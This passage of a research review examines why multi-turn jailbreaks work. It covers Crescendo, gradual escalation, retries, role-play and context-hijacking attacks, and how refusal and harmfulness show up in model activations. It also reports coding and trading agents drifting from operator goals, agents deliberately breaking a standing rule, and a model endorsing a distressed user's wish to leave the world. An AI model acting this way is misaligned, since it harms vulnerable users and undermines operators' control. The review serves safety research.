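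There are three competing explanations for why gradual shifts steer models off task. A long context might weaken a model's safety training, whatever the context contains. Repeated attempts might succeed by chance, since a model's replies are partly random. Or the content and order of the earlier turns might matter. Developers could address length by capping conversations, as Microsoft did with Bing, and chance by limiting retries, but neither limit would do much against a five-turn conversation arranged to steer the model.

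### Length without pressure

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied covert influence, tested the effect of length without persuasion or repetition. They added long, harmless passages on the same subject to 80 harmful requests from HarmBench. A language model wrote the passages in the style of a textbook or encyclopedia, and they did not contain the answer.

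Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 23.7% of the requests without the passages and 58.8% with them. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23.7% to 42.5%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash rose only from 23% to 29%, about five more requests. Mistral-7B refused less often as the context grew, but its success rate fell from 58% to 54.5%, apparently because it became worse at the tasks.

Shah and colleagues conclude that context length itself is a primary cause of weaker safety, but their controls suggest that the subject and position of the added text also matter. When they filled the context with unrelated web page code, the effect on Llama was much smaller. The added text weakened refusals most when it came after the request and much less when it came before. In a chat, the newest message always comes last, so these results probably overstate the effect of a long, harmless conversation on a model's reply.

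Shah and colleagues found that an attacker with a fixed amount of computing would do better to make fewer attempts with some added text than more attempts without it. This held for every amount of computing they considered. They calculated the results from each request's chance of success, which they estimated from 100 runs.

### What retries would achieve by chance

Even a few retries can inflate a success rate. If each try has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An attack can therefore look about eight times as effective over ten turns even if no turn influences the next.

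Repeated tries alone could explain some published results. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time in a single turn. It attributes the difference to adaptation and to the model's defences weakening over time. But if each try had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 88% of the time.

This kind of calculation overstates the effect of retries because it assumes that every request has the same chance of being granted. Suppose a model always grants four requests out of 100, and grants each of the other 96 with a chance of 1%. The average success rate on one try is still about 5%, but ten tries raise it only to about 13%, because most of the original 5% comes from the four requests that always succeed on the first try.

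Retrying alone can get a model to comply with requests it usually refuses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. With one try each, no requests succeeded according to their strictest judge. With 100 tries each and the same wording, half succeeded at least once, though an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. If every request had the same chance of success, 50% after 100 tries would mean about 0.7% per try and about 7% after ten tries.

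Attacks differ in how much they depend on extra exchanges and restarts. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks under their original settings, with up to 50 exchanges, and then with at most ten exchanges and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of X-Teaming, which can start again with a new plan, fell from 57% to 32%. Crescendo's stayed at about 25%, so exchanges beyond the first ten did not raise it. When the researchers swapped components between attacks, the component that writes the messages affected success more than those that revise failed messages or decide when to retry.

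*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of test conversations, also suggests that retries don't fully explain the advantage of conversations over single prompts. It allowed one attempt per prompt or conversation, and conversations still succeeded more often, by a margin that grew with the number of turns. However, it grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, which may have favoured conversations that already worked.

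### A user who keeps asking

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested how three open models respond when a user persists with a harmful request. They used two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model played the user, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

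| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Salmani and Lewis count depth in messages after the opening request, so the sixth reply is at depth 11 and the 51st at depth 101. For the shorter conversations, they had both sides write two versions of every message and followed all 2,048 resulting paths, repeating this ten times. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request.

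Chance alone can't produce this decline, so something in the conversation must have made later replies more likely to be unsafe. If every reply had the same independent probability of being unsafe, a longer conversation would contain more unsafe replies in total, but the safe-response rate would be as high at the 51st reply as at the first.

The model's replies got worse even though the simulated user's messages generally became less harmful. After the first 15 to 20 exchanges, Llama Guard labelled around half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the remaining conversation, generally a larger share than at the start. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history matters, though they caution that a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim. The request for a paragraph using "it" in the Crescendo experiment was one such message.

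The decline could also occur without safety steadily wearing away, if the chance of a safe reply depended only on whether the previous one was safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that throughout a conversation a model has a 10% chance of giving an unsafe reply after a safe one, and a 5% chance of returning to safety after an unsafe one. The safe-response rate would be 90% at the first reply, 58% at the sixth and 33% at the 51st, which is close to several rows of the table. An effect of the previous reply would fit Miao and colleagues' finding that a planted reply with mildly harmful content makes a worse one much more likely.

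Safe-response rates fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six replies and by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45. This timing also suggests that length is not the main cause, because a length effect would be expected to produce more of the decline in the later replies.

Two requests are too few to show how common this decline is, and the results depend on a single judge. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the increasingly adversarial tone of a conversation may influence a judge that reads the whole of it. Some of the late replies may therefore be less harmful than they appear in the table.

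Newer chatbots differ widely in how they respond to a persistent user. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 of them with users who disclosed suicidal thoughts and repeatedly declined referrals to outside help. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half their conversations. Across all conversations, 27% still included a referral after the tenth refusal.

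These users turned the referral down, so a model that drops it is partly doing what they asked. Claude Opus 5, for example, stopped giving crisis lines but still asked about the user's safety. The test is more useful as evidence about timing, because when one short message changes a chatbot's behaviour, neither a long context nor repeated attempts can be responsible.

### The same request, approached differently

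Li and colleagues, whose survey describes multi-turn attacks as a loop, also ran experiments to separate the effect of how turns are arranged from the effects of length and repetition. In the first, they made 100 harmful requests in three ways: directly, up to ten times with slight rewording after each refusal, and gradually over at most ten turns with the foot-in-the-door attack. An attack counted as a success if any reply scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. The last column is calculated from the direct rate and was not part of the experiment.

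| Model | Direct | Repeated | Gradual | Ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Repeating the request had very little effect, even though it made the conversation about as long as a gradual attack. Li and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the order of turns matters more than the length of the conversation.

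It is weaker evidence against chance. The success rates for repeated requests fell far short of the figures in the last column, so the requests were not ten independent tries. One reason may be that the requests differed in difficulty, as in the example where ten tries raised success only from 5% to 13%. Another is that every refusal stayed in the conversation. In the Bayesian account, each refusal would be further evidence that the assistant is strict and would make the next refusal more likely.

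The gradual attack also did about as well as ten independent tries would on three of the four models, which fits the chance explanation. Building up slowly may work mainly by keeping refusals out of the history, so that each turn is something like a fresh chance. The match may be a coincidence, since real retries would fall short of the figures in the last column if requests vary in difficulty. But the experiment can't rule out the chance explanation without a fourth condition, in which the attacker asks once in each of ten new conversations.

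The size of the gradual attack's advantage is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested the same attack on GPT-4o and found that its success rate fell from 87% under its own judge to 18% when three judges had to agree. Crescendo's fell only from 74% to 65%. Li and colleagues scored all three approaches with another judge, so the gradual attack may well remain ahead under a stricter judge, but perhaps by less than 53 percentage points.

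### Testing order directly

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and changed the questions that came before 50 harmful requests. The questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild throughout, or covered the same range in a mixed order.

On Llama-3, the rising order succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for the mixed order. Since the conversations had the same number of turns, neither length nor the number of chances easily explains the gap. The rising order was not necessary on some other models. On Vicuna-7b, rising and mild questions both succeeded 96% of the time, while the mixed order succeeded only 24% of the time. On Mistral, the rising and mixed orders both reached 100%, so the test could not reveal a difference between them.

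Order therefore matters a great deal for some models, but the results don't support a general rule that requests must escalate. On Vicuna-7b, mild questions may have worked because they never provoked a refusal, whereas a mixed order can put a harmful question near the start. The test covered seven models, all of them open and fairly old.

Some evidence from newer models suggests that one earlier step can be enough to make refusals less common. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which a scripted exchange showed the model complying with a smaller request before it received a harmful one. The share of replies that were not refusals rose from 33% to 66% on GPT-5 mini and from 26% to 86% on Gemini 3 Flash, but by only 16 percentage points on Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures count every reply that wasn't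 a refusal, including any that would be useless to an attacker. A single exchange adds very little length, so length seems unlikely to explain the increases.

Adapting to the model's replies also seems to help. Li and colleagues compared three versions of X-Teaming with the same limits on turns and retries. A version that followed one fixed plan succeeded on 54% of requests against GPT-4o and 27% against Gemini 3.1 Flash. A version in which a language model read the whole conversation and then chose among several plans succeeded on 82% and 47%. The adaptive version had both more plans and a better way of choosing among them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

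### Why persistence did little in one study and much in another

Ten repeated requests barely changed how Li and colleagues' models responded, while safe-response rates in Salmani and Lewis's study fell to between 38% and 61% after six replies to a persistent user. The number of turns can't explain the difference, since most of the decline came within the first six replies.

Persistence means different things in the two studies. Li and colleagues' attacker sent nearly the same request again after each refusal. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user could write any follow-up that served its goal, such as asking for part of the answer or building on something the model had conceded. Such a user can arrange a conversation without planning to, so the second study measures repetition and arrangement together.

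The studies also count failures differently. Li and colleagues counted only replies harmful enough to achieve the attacker's goal. Salmani and Lewis used Llama Guard, which could label a reply unsafe even if it gave only part of what the user wanted. They also continued the conversation after the first unsafe reply, so one early concession could affect dozens of later labels, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment it could add at most one success.

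The choice of requests probably matters too. Many people have legitimate reasons to ask for medical advice, and a conversation can easily move in small steps from general information to advice that should come from a doctor. In all three models Salmani and Lewis tested, the safe-response rate ended lower for the medical request than for the weapons request.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

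A cleaner experiment would put the same final request after several different histories and score only the reply to it. Each history would then produce one scored reply, however many turns it contained.

| History before the final request | What it would test |
|---|---|
| None | The model's ordinary chance of complying |
| Unrelated conversation | Length alone |
| The same request, refused several times | Repetition, with refusals left in the context |
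| Related questions in a mixed order | Subject matter |
| The same questions in rising order | Order |

All the histories except the empty one would need to be the same length. The researchers would also need many replies to each request to estimate that request's chance of success and work out what retries in new conversations would achieve. The judge should see only the request and the final reply, since the rest of the conversation might affect its verdict.

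A model's answers depend on the earlier turns, so if researchers reorder the turns and keep the old answers, some will no longer fit the conversation. Generating new answers avoids this but changes the content along with the order. Running both versions would show how much the choice affects the results.

The decline in safe responses that Salmani and Lewis report needs a different test. Researchers could stop a conversation after an unsafe reply, replace that reply with a refusal, and let the conversation continue. If the safe-response rate recovered, the model's own concessions would be the likely cause of the decline. If it stayed low, the user's messages or the length of the conversation would be more likely causes.

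In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar. They removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful attacks and regenerated the final reply, which became safe for 47% of the exchanges they removed. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since a model can reply differently to the same history. Regenerating the reply with nothing removed would show how many.

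## What changes inside the model

He and colleagues could often restore a refusal by removing one exchange from a successful attack, but that doesn't show how the exchange had affected the model. It may have made a harmful request look harmless, or it may have left the harm obvious and weakened only the model's tendency to refuse. The reply could be the same either way. With open models, researchers can examine the numbers a model computes while producing its reply and try to tell the two cases apart.

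### Hidden states and directions

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, using the output of the layer below. Llama-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A token's hidden state can reflect anything earlier in the context but nothing later, so it matters which token's hidden state researchers read.

A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and some concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. To find such a direction, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the hidden states for each set, and subtract:

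r = average state for harmful prompts − average state for harmless prompts

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 6) for harmful prompts and (2, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is the difference, (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with the state (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The harmless average scores 2.8 and the harmful average 7.8, so the new prompt lies 40% of the way from harmless to harmful.

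A score like this shows only a correlation. To test for a causal effect, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Adding r moves the new prompt to (7, 7), which scores 9.8. Subtracting 4.8 times (0.6, 0.8) instead erases the direction, moving the prompt to (1.12, −0.84), which scores zero.

Researchers often use the AUROC to report how well a score separates two groups, such as harmful and harmless examples. In that case, it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

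### Refusal and harmfulness

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models. They compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones, reading the hidden states at the markers between the user's message and the reply. In each model, they found one direction that controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

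Refusal depends mostly, but not entirely, on a single direction in the model's activations. When Arditi and colleagues removed that direction from Llama-2 7B's weights, the model fulfilled 80% of harmful requests without its default system prompt but only 23% with it, so the context could still lead the model to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities, but steering along any of them had much the same effect.

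In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that tested tutors) found that the refusal direction is distinct from the model's representation of harm. Hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last token before the reply grouped by whether the model would refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong.

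*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a causal test in which researchers asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The two directions therefore do different things. The test is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's assessment of harm, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction may have produced that answer whether or not it changed the assessment.

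### Crescendo makes the reply look benign

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal states of two models during Crescendo attacks. The models are Llama-3-8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, extra training that disrupts the model's output when its hidden states resemble those for harmful text. Circuit breakers had cut the success rate of single-prompt attacks to an average of 3.8%, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54% of the time against the hardened model, compared with 64% against the original.

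To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand. For each attack, they kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding exchanges the model read. They trained a small classifier on ordinary single exchanges, 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign, and used it to label the hidden state of each token in the reply as harmful or benign.

As the model read more of the conversation, the classifier labelled fewer tokens in the same reply as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added exchange. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the conversation with a direct request for the harmful content, the classifier labelled many more tokens as harmful. They suggest that no single Crescendo message contains enough explicit harm to move the model out of a benign region, so it never reaches the states that would trigger a refusal.

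Putting the whole conversation into one user message made almost no difference. This fits Miao and colleagues' finding that a planted reply worked nearly as well in the user's message as in the model's turn. Hiding the model's earlier replies from the final one increased the harmful share in some attacks but had little effect in others, so the user's messages probably account for much of the shift.

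The classifier was over 99% accurate on single exchanges, but this is weak evidence of how well it handles long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned to detect some difference other than harmfulness. They also seem to have split their data by token, which could have put tokens from one reply in both the training and test sets and inflated the accuracy. They did not change the hidden states, so they did not show that the benign-looking states cause the model to comply.

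### Harmful conversations become easier to tell apart

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reported a result that at first seems to contradict this. They ran the Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming attacks against small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They read the models' activations at the last token of the user's message instead of in the reply. They found harmfulness directions using 100 harmful goals and 100 benign goals on matching topics, then tested them on 50 new goals of each kind.

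The AUROC rose as the conversations went on, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. It was highest when the model read the full history and generally lower when it read only the latest message, so the signal of harm depended on the accumulated context. An attack that worked purely by hiding its aim should have made the AUROC fall as the conversation went on.

Husieva and Alvarez also found a direction related to refusal, which was largely distinct from the one for harmfulness. They conclude that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. However, they found the refusal-related direction by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, based on a score for the final reply. An attack can also fail because the model gives a vague or useless answer, so this direction only partly reflects refusal.

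AUROC may rise simply because later messages in an attack are more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge. The hidden states could then encode what the user wrote without the model using that information to decide how to reply.

Readings at the last token of a message can also depend on what that token is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the token's identity explained the harmfulness score in 71 of 75 training runs. In Husieva and Alvarez's test set, 47 of the 50 benign goals end in a question mark, compared with 10 of the 50 harmful ones. The attacker wrote new messages for each conversation, so this imbalance may not have carried over. If it did, a direction that partly detected question marks would seem to detect harmfulness better than it does.

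### How both results can hold

The two studies examined different tokens, and a user's message could carry a clear sign of harm while the reply to it resembles harmless text. Bullwinkel and colleagues also examined five attacks that had all worked, whereas Husieva and Alvarez included failed ones. Successful attacks may be the ones whose replies look most benign.

Even on the same tokens, the two measurements could move in opposite directions. Suppose a classifier trained on single exchanges labels a conversation harmful if it scores above 5. Early on, two harmful conversations score 4 and 6, and two benign ones score 3 and 5. The harmful conversation scores higher in three of the four harmful-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Later, the harmful ones score 3 and 4, and the benign ones score 1 and 2. The AUROC is now 1, but the classifier labels every conversation benign because none scores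 above 5.

A fixed classifier can also go wrong because the directions change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model could represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened mainly with information relevant to the conversation. Steering along one direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. So a falling harmfulness score might mean the model represents the reply as less harmful, or that it now represents harm differently.

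### The Assistant Axis

Besides harm, a model's usual assistant character can also shift. *The Assistant Axis* looks for the direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to this character, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play up to 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. To get the direction, they averaged the hidden states over each role's answers, averaged those results across roles, and subtracted this from the average for the model's ordinary answers.

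In all three models, this direction closely matched the main way the roles differed. Consultants and reviewers lay near the assistant end, and bards and ghosts lay far from it. Moving the hidden states away from the assistant end made models more likely to take on a role completely. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen. After a push away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

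The drift the researchers saw in emotional conversations and discussions about the nature of AI was movement along this axis. In 100 simulated conversations on each subject, the models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing. These conversations had no system prompt, so dwindling attention to one can't explain the drift. But in *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found, based only on the models' replies, that 17 of 23 models answered unrelated personal questions less like an assistant after a long coding session.

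The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This is some evidence against the idea that each turn pushes the model a little further away. But the earlier conversation shapes the user's latest message, so gradual build-up could still matter indirectly.

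The movement can also reverse. In one conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen play a broker of inside information, and its hidden states moved far from the assistant end. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought them back. Qwen had answered all the earlier harmful questions, but it then refused the next one in half of the runs.

Being far from the assistant end makes harmful answers more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Across many roles, distance from that end correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers to a later question. The angel and demon roles were about equally far away, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

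### Capping the movement

To test whether the movement causes bad behaviour, the researchers stopped it from going past a set limit, which they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, they replaced the hidden state h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the state's score along it, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If the score is already above τ, nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula raises it to exactly τ and leaves every other direction alone.

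In the two-dimensional example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and τ be 6. The state (4, 3) scores 4.8, which is 1.2 too low. Adding 1.2 times v gives (4.72, 3.96), which scores 6.

Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign a persona by nearly 60%. These jailbreaks originally worked 65–89% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a 60% reduction. Scores held up on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best settings using these same jailbreaks and tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones.

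Capping also helped in conversations that went wrong without a jailbreak. In one, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and eventually wrote about leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama treated the same words as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation, because the user's messages stayed the same and only the hidden states changed. The evidence is strongest for the persona jailbreaks, since the researchers tested ordinary conversations only in a few case studies with simulated users. They did not test leading commercial models or models that reason before answering.

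### When context changes what a word stands for

Context can also change the meaning a model gives to a word. If a story describes a "violin" that barks and chases the postman, a reader soon understands that the word means a dog. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2026) showed in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that something similar happens inside language models, and that an attacker can use it to give an innocent word a harmful meaning. They call the attack Doublespeak.

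In Llama-3-8B, Yona and colleagues found that the early layers represented the word's ordinary meaning and the later layers represented the meaning supplied by the context. The refusal direction had the most effect at a layer before this change. They suggest that the model may check for harm too early, while the word still has its ordinary meaning. Alternatively, the later layers may mix both meanings, with enough of the harmful one to shape the answer but not enough to trigger a refusal. They did not test which explanation is right.

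Either explanation might also apply to the Crescendo experiment in which Llama 2 complied with a request to write a paragraph using "it" but refused when the request named the swear word. A pronoun gets nearly all its meaning from context, so the model may have resolved "it" in layers too late to trigger a refusal. Nobody seems to have examined the model's layers in that experiment.

### Whether a derailed model notices the harm

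A model's hidden states sometimes distinguish harmful content from harmless content even when the model goes on to comply. The best evidence comes from role-play jailbreaks that use a single prompt. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and measured the difference between their hidden states, with and without a fictional frame. On a scale where 1 means the frame did not weaken the difference, successful attacks scored 0.75–0.80 at the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26–0.30.

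Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the hidden states at the start of the reply without changing the prompt. The best settings restored refusals in every case, although the team had chosen the edits using the same requests. In a separate test on new requests, they replaced the output of three of Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads with what those heads produced without the fictional scenario in the prompt. Harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points. These attacks therefore seem to have exploited a weak link between noticing harm and refusing.

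Other single-prompt attacks work differently. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a persona attack weakened the refusal signal before the reply began but left the harmfulness signal strong. An attack that reworded the request did the reverse, and one that disguised the request as code weakened both. The harmfulness signal returned as the model wrote the harmful reply, though less strongly for the code attack. *TrajGuard* (2026) also found that hidden states often looked benign at the end of a jailbreak prompt and moved toward the harmful region during the reply. The harmfulness signal can therefore be weak at first and return partway through the reply without stopping the model from finishing it.

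The evidence on multi-turn attacks is less settled. Husieva and Alvarez's results suggest that models detect harm in the user's messages, while those of Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that models don't detect it in their own replies. Chua and colleagues found strong signs of harm in replies to two of their three attacks, so the failure to detect it may be specific to conversations that build up gradually. But they used a different measure, averaging over the first 32 tokens of each reply, so the comparison is rough.

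Researchers could test this by editing hidden states during a Crescendo attack. If strengthening the harmfulness signal in the reply restored the refusal, the model had probably not detected the harm. If the signal was already strong and only an edit to the refusal direction worked, the model had detected the harm but complied anyway. Researchers would need to make the same edits in harmless conversations, because an edit can make a model refuse almost anything. One edit by Chowdhury and colleagues raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87 percentage points.

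## Drift in agents that work through long tasks

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools for editing files, sending email, trading shares and so on. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the result and chooses again. The context fills with tool results, files, notes and the agent's past actions, and a person writes only a small part of it. In one coding session that Ding and colleagues studied, the user sent 1,242 messages and the agent took 9,643 steps, nearly eight for every message.

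Often nobody watches the agent work, so nobody notices when it starts to stray. Its mistakes can also do more damage than a chatbot's. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about which emails to delete, but an agent with access to the inbox may already have deleted them.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic evaluation of goal drift in *Technical Report*. They had four models manage the portfolio of an invented firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock served only one of these goals. Each step represented three months of trading, and the agent received new prices and money to invest.

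Emails and news stories then pushed the agent towards the other goal without instructing it to change. For example, an investor might write that higher returns would help pensioners. Once the agent had begun to drift, news stories praised the fund's new direction.

Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no pressure:

drift through action = share of money invested according to the goal without pressure − the same share with pressure

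If the agent put 80% of its money into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero. A second score, for drift through inaction, measures how much of the portfolio the agent leaves in the wrong stocks when it should have sold them.

When the system prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Nearly all of this drift disappeared when the prompt stated that this was their only goal and told them to ignore the other. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect reasonable behaviour, since a human manager with a one-line brief might also respond to worried investors.

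In a harder test, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary goal. Once the fund reached a set size, the agent had to notice this, switch to cutting emissions and sell the profitable stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

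Context length doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When the researchers replaced the whole first phase with one repeated token, keeping the length the same, drift was much lower in almost every case. When they replaced the agent's past actions with random text, drift increased with the number of steps replaced. They took this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

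They also swapped histories between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks after its own first phase, but sometimes did when it continued from GPT-4o mini's first phase.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* follows up that last result with newer models in the same trading simulation. Its drift score at each step is

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total money

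A fund with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. If the agent corrects the portfolio, the score returns to zero. The 2025 score was a running total, so it could not return to zero after a correction.

When told to maximise profit and put under pressure for 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift. The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each of the other models continue it for ten more steps. The table compares these results with those of two other tests. In one, a user message contradicted the goal in the system prompt. In the other, the researchers rewrote the system prompt partway through the model's own run to give it the opposite goal.

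| Model | Continuing the drifted run | User contradicts the system prompt | System prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Held the goal | Followed the system prompt in every run | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Held the goal | Followed the system prompt in every run | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking on | Saw the right goal but struggled to return to it | Followed the system prompt more often than with thinking off | Switched |
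| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | Some drift | Mostly followed the user | Kept the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | Saw the right goal but struggled to return to it | Mostly followed the user | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | Adopted the drift | Mostly followed the user | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Third best at following the system prompt | Kept the old goal |

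The middle test measures how well a model follows the instruction hierarchy, in which an operator's system prompt takes priority over a user's message. Except for the two GPT-5 models, results on this test predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B followed the hierarchy fairly well and still adopted the drift. This may be because the hierarchy only helps a model choose between conflicting instructions, and GPT-4o-mini's past trades are not instructions.

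All the models continued the same drifted run, so the results could partly depend on its details. They also inherited GPT-4o-mini's portfolio along with its text. In a version with a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps of taking over. The other models generally put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. Part of this may be confusion about the task, since GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently only when told explicitly in the system prompt that the budget included stocks the fund already owned. The same change made little difference to most other models.

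*The Handoff Tax* (2026) found a related effect in coding, where a model that takes over a job inherits half-finished code as well as a history. Passing on less of the history helped when a stronger model took over from a weaker one, but hurt when the order was reversed.

The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent sorted a queue of patients. Of the models that continued a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

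An agent that keeps to its goal in one task may drift in another. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 small tasks in a row and a standing rule, such as to favour speed over repeated security checks. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini, which had kept to its goal in the trading simulation, deliberately broke the rule in none of its runs at the first task but in all of them by the ninth. When the rule was to favour security and the comments supported speed, the model drifted little. Agents seem to drift more easily towards values they have already learned in training. However, some of the comments were direct orders, so these results partly reflect conflicting instructions.

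### Changes of character in coding sessions

An agent's persona can drift even when its goal stays the same. Ding and colleagues collected 57 long sessions from 29 people who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. To measure persona drift without disturbing a session, they copied its context, asked the model an unrelated question there, and then discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. The drift is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

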